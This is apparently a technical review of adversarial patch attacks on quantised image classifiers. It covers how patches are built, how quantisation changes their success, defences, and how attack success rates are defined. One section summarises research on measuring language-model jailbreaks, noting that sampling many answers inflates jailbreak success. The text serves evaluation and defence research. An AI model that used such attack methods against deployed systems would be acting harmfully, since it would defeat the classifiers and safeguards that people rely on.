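# Measuring adversarial defences on unseen patches and bit-widths: attack success rate on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

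## Adversarial patches, quantised networks and the claims made for defences

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and gives a score to each class in a fixed list, such as "cat" or "lorry". The class with the highest score is its prediction. Most current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic with coefficients, called weights, that start out random and that training then adjusts. A training algorithm runs labelled pictures (the training set) through the network and computes a single number, the loss, that measures how wrong the scores are. It then calculates the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Researchers evaluate the finished network on a test set of pictures not used in training. Its clean accuracy is the share of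 unaltered test images it classifies correctly.

Research in this field often uses two public image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although neither was built to test attacks. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, with 10,000 reserved for testing. It is small enough for a modest laboratory to train many variants of a network on it. The version of ImageNet described in *PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) has about 1.3 million training images and 50,000 test images in 1,000 classes. Its photographs are far larger, and networks commonly process them at 224 × 224 pixels.

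### What a patch does to an image

The gradient that trains a network also serves an attacker. If the weights stay fixed and the pixels vary, the gradient shows which changes to the picture would raise the loss, and an attacker can follow it until the prediction goes wrong. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, confined to a small region of the image, that someone has optimised in this way or a similar one. Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2026), in *TriQDef*, a paper that proposes a defence for low-precision networks, write the patched image as

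x_adv = x(1 − M) + PM

Here x is the original image, P holds the patch's pixel values, and M is a mask the same size as the image, equal to 1 where the patch sits and 0 everywhere else. The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so the patch replaces the original pixels where M is 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. A 6 × 6 patch on a CIFAR-10 image covers 36 of 1,024 pixels, about 3.5%. A 50 × 50 patch on a 224 × 224 ImageNet image covers about 5%.

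Most earlier attacks instead changed every pixel by a very small amount. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard example, takes many small steps along the gradient and brings any pixel that moves too far from its original value back within the limit. *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2024) lets each colour value change by at most 8 on the usual 0 to 255 scale, which a person would hardly notice. A patch attack has no such limit on the pixels inside its mask, but it cannot change any pixels outside it.

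In 2024, Guesmi and colleagues proposed what they considered a likely explanation for why patches might withstand low precision better than faint noise does. Rounding tends to put a faintly altered value into the same bin as the original, which removes the alteration, whereas a high-contrast patch survives. The explanation is plausible, but the effect of rounding is only one of several differences between the two kinds of attack.

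The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked images on which the attack achieves its goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the network predicts the class the attacker chose. An ASR therefore means little without knowing the attack's goal and which images were counted.

### Four ways to make a patch

*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the universal patch, which later papers call GAP, for Google Adversarial Patch. The patch was designed so that anyone could print it and put it into any scene, so it could not be tuned to one picture. Each training step draws an image x, a location l and a transformation t (a rotation or a rescaling) at random, pastes the patch in accordingly, and adjusts the patch to raise the probability of a target class ŷ. The goal is to find the patch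 p that maximises the average of log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)), where A is the pasting operation. In the paper's demonstration, the network VGG16 classified a photograph of a table with a banana on it as "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed patch beside the banana, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

*LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018), short for localized and visible adversarial noise, uses a smaller patch that is added digitally rather than printed. The noise covers about 2% of the pixels and stays away from the main object. The optimisation raises the target class's score while lowering the original class's score. A patch fitted to one image and one position was brittle, because shifting it by a single pixel brought the original class back. *LaVAN* therefore also trains patches over 100 images and random positions, much as Brown and colleagues had done.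 On 100 new ImageNet photographs, these patches made the target class the top answer in 74.1% of attempts. That figure is for noise kept within the ordinary range of pixel values. The paper also has a stronger variant whose values go outside that range, which no camera could produce, so a result labelled "LaVAN" is hard to interpret without knowing which variant was used.

Both methods keep the outline of the patch fixed. The deformable patch representation (DPR) in *Shape Matters*, by Chen, Li and colleagues, optimises the outline too. The patch is a polygon defined by a centre point and a ring of rays, and changing the lengths of the rays changes its shape. A pixel is either inside or outside the polygon, which provides no useful gradient, so the method replaces this test with a steep smooth curve. Shape and texture can then be optimised together, with a penalty whenever the patch exceeds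 its permitted area. In the late iterations, the mask becomes strictly 0 or 1 again and only the texture keeps changing. ResNet-152 made errors on 3.3% of images with circular patches covering about 3% of the image, and on 23.6% with deformed patches covering about 2.4%.

PatchAttack needs no gradient from the network it attacks. Yang and colleagues first used a separate network to build a dictionary of textures, 30 for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A search program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) then chooses a texture, a piece of it to cut out, and a place to paste it. The program submits the altered picture to the network, which counts as one query, and reads the output scores. The lower the probability of the true class, the higher the reward. Against the network ResNet-50, with up to eight patches of 2% each, the attack reduced accuracy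 on 1,000 images from 72.8% to 0.3%, using an average of 983 queries per image. The patches covered 3.1% of the picture on average. Unlike GAP, PatchAttack fits its patches to each image and to the network it attacks.

### Storing a network in fewer bits

Networks normally store each number in 32 bits. Quantisation rounds these numbers to fewer bits so that networks run faster and use less memory on phones and other small devices. The bit-width is the number of bits used for each weight and each activation (an intermediate result inside the network).

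Uniform quantisation spaces the permitted values evenly, at a distance called the scale, s. To quantise a weight w, one divides it by s, rounds to the nearest whole number q, and stores q. The network then computes with s × q in place of w. The TriQDef experiments use the symmetric version, in which zero maps to zero and the grid extends equally far on both sides. A simple choice of scale for b bits is the largest weight in the group divided by 2^(b−1) − 1. Suppose the largest weight is 1 and the weight to be stored is 0.40.

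| Bit-width | Permitted values | Scale s | 0.40 ÷ s | Stored q | Value used | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 0.0079 | 50.8 | 51 | 0.402 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.143 | 2.8 | 3 | 0.429 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

At 8 bits the network barely changes. At 2 bits every weight in the group becomes −1, 0 or 1, and this one disappears altogether. (The "32-bit" column in papers on the subject usually means no rounding at all.)

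Post-training quantisation (PTQ) applies this rounding to a finished network. The engineer runs a small calibration set through the network to choose good scales, without retraining the weights. PTQ needs little computing, but Guesmi and colleagues noted in 2024 that it tends to lose more accuracy than quantisation-aware training (QAT), especially at low bit-widths. QAT simulates the rounding during training. It keeps full-precision weights, rounds them on each pass through the network and measures the loss with the rounded values, so the network learns weights that lose little accuracy when rounded. It also needs the whole training set and much more computing than PTQ.

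In QAT, moving the weight in the example from 0.40 to 0.41 leaves its 4-bit value at 0.429. The loss does not change, so the true gradient is zero and training would make no progress. The straight-through estimator avoids this by using the rounded value in the forward pass and, in the backward pass, treating rounding as if it left its input unchanged. The gradient for the rounded weight therefore passes directly to the background weight.

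This approximation is useful, but an attacker who computes gradients through a quantised network may be relying on it too. This can cause gradient masking, in which the model's gradients mislead the attack and make the model look more robust than it is. Guesmi and colleagues suspected gradient masking in their 2024 tests with PGD. Networks at 2 and 4 bits held up slightly better than the others at moderate attack strengths, but nearly all accuracy vanished at every bit-width once the permitted change reached 0.04 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

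### What the attacker knows

In the white-box setting, the attacker has complete knowledge of the network, including its structure and weights, and can compute gradients on it directly. *PatchCleanser* (2021), a paper on a patch defence, classes both the universal patch and LaVAN as white-box attacks. Chen and colleagues ran all their comparisons in this setting, reasoning that it better reflects a model's robustness.

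Other attackers have access only to a different network, the source model. They optimise the patch on that network and use it unchanged on the victim model, which is called a transfer attack. Brown and colleagues tried this by training a patch on four networks and testing it on a fifth. It worked less well, and Yang and colleagues point out that patches covering less than 10% of the image did not fool the fifth network at a high rate. For quantised networks, the source and the victim can be versions of the same model. A company might publish a model at full precision and ship a 4-bit version in a camera, and anyone could then use the published model to make patches against the camera's version.

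In the third setting, the attacker can only submit images and read the outputs, as in PatchAttack. Some systems return scores for every class, while others return only the winning label, and having only the label makes the search slower. Papers use "black-box" for both this setting and transfer, although they test a defence differently. A defence that only disrupts transfer from a source model does not protect against an attacker who can query the victim model ten thousand times. All three settings also vary in whether the attacker knows that a defence is in place and has designed the attack around it.

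### Two defences that serve as yardsticks

Patch-based adversarial training (PBAT) trains the network on images that already carry adversarial patches, under their correct labels. Later papers usually cite the 2020 version by Rao, Stutz and Schiele, who also optimised the patch's location. At each training step, the trainer makes patches that raise the current network's loss, or takes some from a stock prepared earlier, and pastes them onto part of the batch. The trainer then updates the weights using the clean and patched images together. PBAT can be used either during QAT or before PTQ. How well the defence generalises depends on the patches used, because training lowers the loss on those patches and any resistance to other sizes, patterns or bit-widths is a by-product. Guesmi and colleagues argue that this resistance is often small.

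Double-Win Quant (DWQ), which Fu and colleagues published in 2021, uses quantisation as the defence. Rounding the same weights to 8 bits and to 4 bits produces two somewhat different networks, and an attack tuned to one may fail against the other. DWQ therefore picks a bit-width at random during training, so that a single network learns to work at several, and again when the network is in use, so that the attacker cannot know which version will process the image. The defence relies on attacks transferring badly between bit-widths. That is a reasonable hope for faint noise but much less obviously so for patches, and Guesmi and colleagues class DWQ among the defences that mainly address pixel-level noise. A test that fixes the bit-width at run time leaves out the random draw, so it measures only the effect of the training.

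### From the combinations tested to the rest

Nobody can test a defence under every condition, and a paper typically reports a few dozen combinations. In 2024, Guesmi and colleagues tried four patch sizes on CIFAR-10, from 6 × 6 to 12 × 12, and five bit-widths: 32, 8, 5, 4 and 2. The attacker may make the patch at any of these bit-widths and the victim may run at any of them, so the three gradient-based attacks covered here already give 3 × 4 × 5 × 5 = 300 combinations, before anyone moves the patch or changes the network's architecture.

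Some papers hold out combinations of patch and quantisation for testing. Guesmi and colleagues claim that TriQDef lowers ASR by over 40% on combinations unseen in training. But researchers still chose and tested those combinations. Anyone who deploys the network will encounter others, and relies on inferring from a low ASR on the tested combinations that the network is safe on the untested ones.

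## How attack success rate is defined, and when two rates can be compared

Researchers compute attack success rate (ASR) in at least five ways, and the choice can change the result by many percentage points for the same network and patch. Much of the difference comes from how they count images that the network misclassified before the attack.

Suppose a network classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly, a clean accuracy of 80%. An attacker then pastes a patch onto all 1,000. Of the 800 images the network originally classified correctly, 600 stay right and 200 become wrong. Of the 200 it originally misclassified, 20 become right because the patch happens to shift the scores toward the correct class. The network now classifies 620 images correctly, so its robust accuracy (the share of all test images classified correctly under the attack) is 62%. In the table below, C is clean accuracy,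 R is robust accuracy, f(x) is the network's prediction for an image x, x′ is the patched image, and t is the class the attacker wants the network to predict.

| Definition | Formula | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Error on all attacked images | 1 − R | 380 ÷ 1,000 = 38% |
| Error among images first classified correctly | images that go from right to wrong ÷ images right when clean | 200 ÷ 800 = 25% |
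| Relative fall in accuracy | (C − R) ÷ C | (80 − 62) ÷ 80 = 22.5% |
| Changed prediction | images with f(x′) ≠ f(x) ÷ all images | between 22% and 40% |
| Targeted success | images with f(x′) = t ÷ images counted | depends on the target class |

### Which images count, and what counts as success

*Vax-a-Net* (2020), a paper on training networks to resist patches, uses the error on all attacked images as its untargeted rate. It measures the share of patched images that the network still classifies correctly and counts the rest as successful attacks. In the example, this gives 38%, which includes 180 images that the network misclassified both with and without the patch. A patch with no effect would still have a success rate of 20% by this measure.

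Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, count only the images that the network classified correctly before the attack, and measure the share that the attack causes it to misclassify. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, use the same formula but call the result the "fooling rate". They simulate an attack on radar images in which metal reflectors placed on and around a vehicle make a classifier misidentify it.

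The relative fall in accuracy is a practical measure because readers can calculate it from two published accuracies. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues state that accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy times (1 − ASR), which makes ASR the relative fall. In their set-up it always equals the error among images first classified correctly, because they attack only those images and count all the others as wrong. In the example, their accuracy under attack would be 60%, giving a relative fall of (80 − 60) ÷ 80 = 25%. If a study patches every image instead, the 20 accidental corrections raise accuracy under attack to 62%, and the relative fall is 22.5%. The relative fall can therefore understate but never overstate the error among images first classified correctly.

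*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), which tests 13 black-box attacks on ImageNet classifiers, counts an attack as successful whenever the prediction changes, regardless of the true label. The 20 corrections therefore count as successes along with the 200 new errors. The other 180 images were misclassified both times, but some may have moved from one wrong class to another, so the rate in the example could be anywhere from 22% to 40%.

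For a targeted attack, the analyst must also decide whether to count images that already belong to the target class. Suppose 1,000 images are split evenly among ten classes, as in CIFAR-10, and the target class is "lorry". The network classifies 150 patched images as lorries, and 80 of them really are lorries. Counting all the images gives a success rate of 15%. Leaving out the 100 lorry images gives 70 ÷ 900, or 7.8%. *Vax-a-Net* refers to images "misclassified" as the attacker's class, which taken literally excludes images that belong to it. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) includes them. The choice matters far less with 1,000 classes, because an average class makes up only 0.1% of the images. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025), a paper on patches that are hard to see, applies a further filter and measures targeted success only on images the network first classified correctly.

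The attacker's goal alone can change which network looks safer. Pintor and colleagues optimised ten patches of 50 × 50 pixels on three older networks, aiming each patch at one ImageNet class. They pasted each patch onto 5,000 test images and tested other networks on the patched images, including a MobileNet with ordinary training and a ResNet-50 that Wong, Rice and Kolter had trained on adversarial images.

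| Measure | MobileNet | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Error on all patched images | 45.9% | 61.5% |
| Relative fall in accuracy | 26.6% | 28.0% |
| Targeted success | 1.7% | 0.3% |

The ResNet-50 looks worse on both untargeted measures and better on the targeted one. Pintor and colleagues found the same near-zero targeted rate in all three adversarially trained networks they examined closely, although each lost a good deal of accuracy. Targeted success can also be defined more or less strictly. On GoogLeNet, the patches made the target class the top answer in 9.0% of cases, but put it among the top five in 32.6%.

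### Combining positions and settings

A patch can be placed anywhere in an image, so a study that tries several positions has to combine the results. For example, a patch tested on four images might fool the classifier on images A and B when placed in the top left corner, but only on image C when placed in the bottom right. The success rates are 50% and 25%, so the mean over positions is 37.5% and the worst single position gives 50%. If the attack counts as successful on an image when either position works, the rate is 75%. This last figure uses the worst position for each image, so it can never be lower than the other two.

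More attempts widen the gap between the success rate at a single position and the combined rate across several. If a patch succeeds 25% of the time at each of four independent positions, it fails at all four with probability 0.75⁴, or about 0.32, so it succeeds at one or more of them 68% of the time. Results at different positions are rarely independent, because some images are easier to attack than others. The combined rate could be anywhere from 25%, if the patch succeeded on the same quarter of the images at every position, to 100%, if it succeeded on a different quarter at each. To calculate it, a researcher needs to know which images the patch succeeded on at each position, not just the success rate there.

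The CIFAR-10 results that Guesmi and colleagues published in 2024 show how much the summaries can differ. For LaVAN against ResNet-56, the mean success rate over all patch sizes and bit-widths is 84.1%, and the highest is 95.6%, for a 12 × 12 patch against the 32-bit network. Shifting or rotating the 6 × 6 patch changed the success rate much less. At 2 bits, the rates for the original patch and seven altered versions were between 70.1% and 73.1%. But the share of images fooled by at least one of these eight versions could be anywhere from 73.1% to 100%.

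The right way to summarise attack success rates across settings depends on who chooses the setting. An attacker chooses the size and position of a sticker, so it is reasonable to report the highest success rate over sizes and positions. The manufacturer chooses the bit-width of a camera, so a maximum that comes from the 32-bit version is of little use to someone buying the 4-bit version. A mean over settings describes an attacker who picks at random from the researcher's list, and the researcher can lower it by adding settings in which the attack is weak.

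Taking the worst setting for each image assumes an attacker who can fit the patch to the image or try again after a failure. PatchAttack works this way. Dutta and Zhang's *IAP* also chooses the location for each image, and it allows up to three restarts if the attack fails. Pintor and colleagues' *ImageNet-Patch* instead places each patch at random, rotated by up to 22.5 degrees and shifted by up to 68 pixels from the centre, so its rate is an average over placements. The rates from *IAP* and *ImageNet-Patch* therefore measure different things, even where both papers test the same architecture.

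Averaging over classes raises a smaller version of the same problem. Lemeire and colleagues calculate the fooling rate for each class of vehicle and then average the rates, which gives every class equal weight. Suppose an attack fools 9 of 90 correctly classified images in one class and 15 of 30 in another. The class average is 30%, but the attack has fooled only 20% of the images overall (24 of 120).

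### Robust accuracy and the size of the attack

Djilani and colleagues chose ASR over robust accuracy because the models they compared had different clean accuracies. A network that classifies 60% of clean images correctly will usually stay below 60% under attack however well it resists, so robust accuracy reflects both clean accuracy and resistance to attack. This seems a good reason, but their formula only partly solves the problem because it still counts images that the network misclassified before the attack. Measuring error only on images first classified correctly would fit the purpose better. Someone deploying a network still needs to know its robust accuracy, because every error matters whatever caused it, and a ranking by ASR alone can reverse when clean accuracy is taken into account.

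Either measure describes an attack of one particular strength. The attack budget limits how far pixels may change, how much of the picture a patch may cover, and how many steps or queries the optimisation may take. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, point out that an attack can do well when one amount of change is allowed and poorly when another is. Patch area also matters a great deal. Dutta and Zhang's attack on an ImageNet network reached a targeted success rate of 72.2% with patches covering 2% of the image and 99.4% with patches covering 14%.

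Changing the budget can also reverse a comparison between networks. Guesmi and colleagues attacked 5-bit versions of two ImageNet networks with LaVAN at three noise percentages, which control how much of the image the patch covers.

| Noise percentage | ASR on ResNet34, 5-bit | ASR on ResNet18, 5-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 64.8% | 58.2% |
| 0.08 | 64.9% | 66.4% |
| 0.10 | 66.3% | 72.6% |

ResNet18 looks safer against the smallest patch and less safe against the other two. The difference is small at 0.08 but more than 6 points for the smallest and largest patches. If a paper reported only one row, the choice of patch size would determine which network looked safer.

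The usual remedy is to plot robust accuracy against the budget. A steep drop means that a small increase in the budget greatly reduces accuracy, and a smaller area under the curve means a more effective attack. Cinà and colleagues warn that the area also depends on where the curve starts, so it is not a fair way to compare models with different clean accuracies. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead fix the success rate at 90% and report the smallest change to the pixels that achieves it. For a patch defence, the equivalent would be the smallest patch that fools the network on 90% of the images it first classified correctly.

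A low ASR can also come from a badly run attack. AttackBench, a benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, compares attacks rather than defences and has covered 102 attacks on nine networks. It allows every attack the same number of passes through the network and keeps the best altered image each one finds. For each network, it then draws a curve of the lowest accuracy any attack reached at each budget. An attack's optimality score measures how closely its own curve follows this one, and a score of 100% means no other attack did better at any budget.

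APGD, a variant of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, had an optimality of 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues say that such gaps often result from details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss function. The same defence would look more robust when tested with the weaker code. AttackBench covers attacks that limit the total change to an image, so its scores do not apply to patch attacks, but there is little reason to think that patch software avoids this problem. The reference curve is also limited by the strength of the attacks used to build it.

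### Conditions for comparing two rates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out when two success rates can support a claim that one system is safer than another. Their running example is jailbreaking, which means getting a language model to comply with a harmful request that it should refuse. They treat an ASR as an estimate, from a sample, of an underlying probability of success. To define that probability, a researcher has to specify

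- what response counts as a success
- the population of goals from which the test cases come
- what the attacker knows and is allowed to do
- how the results of several attempts combine into one result per goal

Two rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that comparing the underlying probabilities makes sense for the claim being made. The second is measurement validity, which means that each observed rate measures its underlying probability. Chouldechova and colleagues liken a failure of coherence to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Sampling error is a separate problem, so a larger sample would not fix that trial.

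Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, with success rates of 89% and 31% on the same model. The researchers got the higher rate by sampling 392 answers to each harmful request and judging the most promising one, and the lower rate by taking a single answer. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so comparing the two rates gives little evidence about which method is better. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled repeatedly from related models, the success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% under most settings, but the rate of at least one success in 49 tries rose as the settings made the answers more varied.

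This part of the argument applies almost unchanged to image classifiers. A patch tried at one random position has a different underlying probability of success from a patch scored on the best of four, and the probability also differs between attacks when what is available to the attacker differs. In *Vax-a-Net*, the patches used against older defences came from the undefended network, because gradients usually could not pass through the defences' extra layers. The paper's own defence was also tested against patches optimised on the defended network, so a fair comparison with the older defences uses only the patches from the undefended network. The choice of source model can change the success rate substantially. Djilani and colleagues raised one attack's success rate on the most robust models from 1.26% to 12.55% by building it on models that were themselves robust.

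Chouldechova and colleagues recommend comparing any jailbreak that gets many tries with asking the plain question the same number of times. With 50 plain attempts per request, they got at least one success on 83% of 160 requests. This advice needs some adapting for image classifiers, because an ordinary one gives the same answer every time it sees the same picture, so repetition doesn't help the attacker. Double-Win Quant (DWQ) is an exception because its bit-widths are random. If a patch works at only one of four equally likely bit-widths, a single submission succeeds 25% of the time, and four independent submissions succeed at least once 68% of the time. A published rate for such a defence should come with the number of submissions.

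Much of what they say about measurement validity concerns judges, the people or programs that decide whether a language model's answer was harmful. A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still bias the comparison between them. In their example, both systems have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two. An image classifier needs no such judge, because a program can check its prediction against the correct label in the test set. Labels can still be wrong, and a patch can hide the labelled object, but these problems are much smaller than the difficulty of deciding whether a paragraph is harmful.

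Chouldechova and colleagues also found that some supposedly harmful requests were harmless, such as a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Answering it is harmless, but the test counts the answer as a successful attack. The nearest equivalent for a classifier is an image that the network misclassifies without any patch, and excluding those images removes the problem. It is harder to tell whether the test images resemble what a deployed camera will see, and the same difficulty applies to the requests used to test language models.

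They limit their formal set-up to attacks made through prompts and say that attacks using a model's weights would need a different one. Many patch attacks use the weights, but the requirement to define the same probability on both sides of a comparison doesn't depend on whether an attack uses them, so it seems safe to apply it to patch attacks too.

### A harmless patch as a control

Even a plain square can cause errors, because it covers part of the picture. A 12 × 12 patch hides 14% of a CIFAR-10 image, and if it covers a bird's head, the network may fail, as a person might, because it can't see what identifies the bird. A harmless-patch control measures this effect. The experimenter pastes a grey square of the same size onto the same images at the same positions and calculates the success rate by the same formula. Any amount by which the adversarial patch's success rate exceeds the grey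 square's is due to its pattern.

Lemeire and colleagues ran a control of this kind. Their optimised reflectors had an average fooling rate of 69.1%. The rate fell to 7.4% when they chose the reflectors' positions and orientations at random, still spreading them around the vehicle so that one faced the radar from any side. The mere presence of bright objects near the vehicle therefore explains little of the attack's success. Pintor and colleagues pasted random patches onto ImageNet pictures and tested 127 networks. Accuracy under the random patches rose almost linearly with clean accuracy. The relation was looser under optimised patches, so clean accuracy was a poorer guide to a network's accuracy under a real attack.

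The control also helps in comparing defences. Suppose an adversarial patch causes two defended networks to each misclassify 20% of the images they first got right, and a grey square does the same for 15% in the first network and 3% in the second. The first network's errors come mostly from the object being covered, whereas the second's come mostly from the adversarial pattern. The two networks therefore need different improvements, which the ASR alone would not show.

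Subtracting one rate from the other gives only a rough guide, because the two patches may cause errors on different images. In the example of 800 correctly classified images, the adversarial patch caused 200 misclassifications. Suppose the grey square causes 40, and 30 of those are among the same 200 images. Subtraction gives (200 − 40) ÷ 800, or 20%. The more useful figure comes from counting the images that the model misclassifies with the adversarial patch but not with the grey square. There are 170 of these, or 21.3%.

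Grey is not perfectly neutral either, since it may stand out sharply in one picture and look like road surface in another. Random noise or a piece of an unrelated photograph is therefore worth trying as well. For a targeted attack, a small photograph of the target object is a stricter test, because labelling a picture that contains a banana as "banana" is hardly an error.

The control also needs the same number of attempts as the attack. A grey square that causes errors 3% of the time at each of four independent positions will cause at least one error 11% of the time, so comparing the 68% from the earlier example with 3% would overstate the patch's effect. With quantised networks, the experimenter has to repeat the control at every bit-width, because rounding may make a network worse at recognising partly covered objects. Without a grey-square control at 2 bits, the experimenter can't distinguish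 that weakness from a weakness to adversarial patterns.

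## Experiments that transfer patches from one bit-width to another

In 2024, Guesmi and colleagues tested whether quantisation by itself stops adversarial patches. They optimised each patch on a 32-bit network and then applied it unchanged to versions of the network at 8, 5, 4 and 2 bits. None of the networks had a defence. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2025) and the TriQDef paper (Guesmi and colleagues) both reprint many of the results. The three papers share most of their measurements, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

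### LaVAN and GAP on CIFAR-10

With 6 × 6 LaVAN patches, the ASR on five CIFAR-10 networks fell by only 9 to 13 percentage points between 32 and 2 bits, and was still 73% to 77% at 2 bits. Brown and colleagues' universal patch, GAP, lost far more of its effect. The table gives ASRs in per cent for networks quantised with QAT, with two versions of some rows because the papers report different values.

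| Attack and victim | 32-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaVAN, ResNet-56 | 86.43 | 83.24 | 76.22 | 73.08 |
| GAP, ResNet-56 | 84.40 | 56.69 | 54.22 | 47.91 |
| LaVAN, VGG-19 | 88.95 | 85.56 | 79.81 | 77.19 |
| GAP, VGG-19 (TriQDef) | 95.79 | 59.65 | 48.70 | 40.69 |
| GAP, VGG-19 (2024) | 95.71 | 52.04 | 48.90 | 64.24 |
| GAP, VGG-16 (TriQDef) | 95.71 | 64.24 | 52.04 | 48.90 |
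| GAP, VGG-16 (2024) | 95.79 | 39.65 | 48.70 | 40.69 |

In the TriQDef paper, Guesmi and colleagues report the fall from 95.79% to 40.69% for VGG-19, but in 2024 they reported it for VGG-16, with a different 8-bit value. The remaining two GAP rows contain the same four numbers, but three of them appear at different bit-widths. For example, 64.24% is the 2-bit result in 2024 and the 8-bit result in TriQDef.

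LaVAN on VGG-19 has a similar problem. The main table in the 2024 paper shows its success rate falling by 12 points from 32 bits to 2 bits, but a second table, on patch size, shows a small rise for the 6 × 6 patch, from 88.17% to 90.95%. The second table also has identical rows for 6 × 6 and 10 × 10 patches.

ResNet-56 is the safer basis for comparison because its figures are the same wherever they appear. GAP loses 36 points on it when moving from 32 to 2 bits, and LaVAN loses 13. On VGG-19, GAP loses at least 31 points in either version. How well patches work after quantisation therefore depends a good deal on the attack.

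The attacks' goals may explain some of this difference. The GAP patches in the 2024 paper were targeted, designed to make the network classify every image as class 9, the lorry. Guesmi and colleagues describe targeted patches as a harder test than their main experiments, which suggests that the LaVAN results are untargeted. A GAP patch could produce "lorry" much less often at 2 bits and still cause many errors. Scoring both attacks on targeted and untargeted success would separate the effect of the patch from the effect of the goal.

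Attack success also depends on the type of quantisation. On an 8-bit ResNet-56, GAP had an ASR of 82.40% with dynamic quantisation, which does the rounding while the network is running, and 56.69% with QAT. On VGG-16, however, dynamic quantisation cut GAP's ASR from 95.79% to 41.78%, so a dynamically quantised model isn't always easier to attack.

### Other architectures, positions and sizes

LaVAN patches also worked on architectures they were not made for. Guesmi and colleagues tried eight source-victim pairings among two ResNets and two VGG networks. The ASR was between 77% and 85% when the victim ran at 32 bits, and between 70% and 76% when it ran at 2 bits. Changing both the architecture and the precision thus lowered the ASR only a little more than changing the precision alone.

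Targeted GAP patches gave much less regular results. A patch made on VGG-19 succeeded on 69.1% of images against a 32-bit VGG-16 but on only 19.3% against a 32-bit ResNet-56. If the test set includes real lorries and they count as successes, a harmless patch would score about 10%, so 19.3% is a weak attack.

Several quantised victims were also easier to fool than the full-precision network. GAP patches from VGG-16 had an ASR of 20.2% on ResNet-20 at 32 bits (standard deviation about 3 points) and 44.9% at 8 bits (about 2 points). Random placement of the patch is therefore unlikely to explain the rise. The standard deviations don't cover the variation between patches optimised from different starting points, which could be larger. Still, these results count against a simple rule that fewer bits mean less transfer.

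Shifting or rotating a LaVAN patch had little effect on its ASR at any bit-width. Even a shift of 18 pixels both across and down lowered the 6 × 6 patch's ASR on ResNet-56 by only 4 points at 32 bits and 3 points at 2 bits. Guesmi and colleagues used the version of LaVAN trained over many images and positions, which is probably why the ASR fell so little.

An attacker can recover most of the success lost to rounding by using a bigger patch. Against the 2-bit ResNet-56, a 12 × 12 patch succeeded on 84.9% of images, close to the 86.4% that the 6 × 6 patch achieved at 32 bits. But the bigger patch covers four times the area, and without a grey-square control the experiment can't show how many of the extra errors come from hiding the object.

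### ImageNet and a conflict over labels

LaVAN lost much more of its effect on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. At a noise percentage of 0.10, its success rate on ResNet-34 was 99.31% at 32 bits, 66.32% at 5 bits, 63.56% at 4 bits and 56.31% at 2 bits. Most of the drop came between 32 and 5 bits. ResNet-18 followed the same pattern, falling from 99.98% at 32 bits to 72.63% at 5 bits and 65.76% at 2 bits.

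Even rounding to 8 bits greatly reduced attack success on ImageNet. LaVAN's success rate fell from 89.1% to 60.1% on Inception-v3, and that of the deformable patch (DPR) fell from 83.5% to 59.3% on ResNet-34. On CIFAR-10, LaVAN's rate fell by 2 to 3.5 points. The large drops on ImageNet are odd, because rounding to 8 bits barely changes the weights.

One possible reason is that QAT retrains the network, which may make the 8-bit version differ from the 32-bit one in ways that have little to do with rounding. But two transformer networks, Swin-S and DeiT-B, showed a similar fall with PTQ, which does no retraining. LaVAN succeeded on 90% to 94% of images at 32 bits and on 62% to 65% at 8 bits. Rounding the activations may have had a larger effect than rounding the weights.

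A useful control for the QAT results would be to train a second 32-bit network from a different random start and test the patch on it. If the patch loses 25 points there as well, the drop at 8 bits is little evidence that quantisation makes the patch less effective.

It is also unclear which kind of quantisation the ResNet results describe. Guesmi and colleagues labelled the ResNet-34 and ResNet-18 networks as QAT in 2024 and placed the same table under a QAT heading in 2025, but they present all 24 figures as PTQ results in the appendix to the TriQDef paper.

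Robustness can differ greatly between QAT and PTQ. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 against faint noise, then quantised it to 4 bits with each method. Under a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack, the network classified 47.8% of images correctly after PTQ but only 0.1% after QAT on ordinary images, because the retraining had removed the earlier protection.

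Reporting the quantisation method matters most at 2 bits. Li and colleagues could not produce a working 2-bit network with PTQ, but QAT from a random start produced one with 87.0% clean accuracy. Other PTQ methods may do better. Still, a broken network misclassifies most images with or without a patch, so a 2-bit ASR is hard to interpret without the quantisation method and the clean accuracy.

### How faint noise behaves on quantised networks

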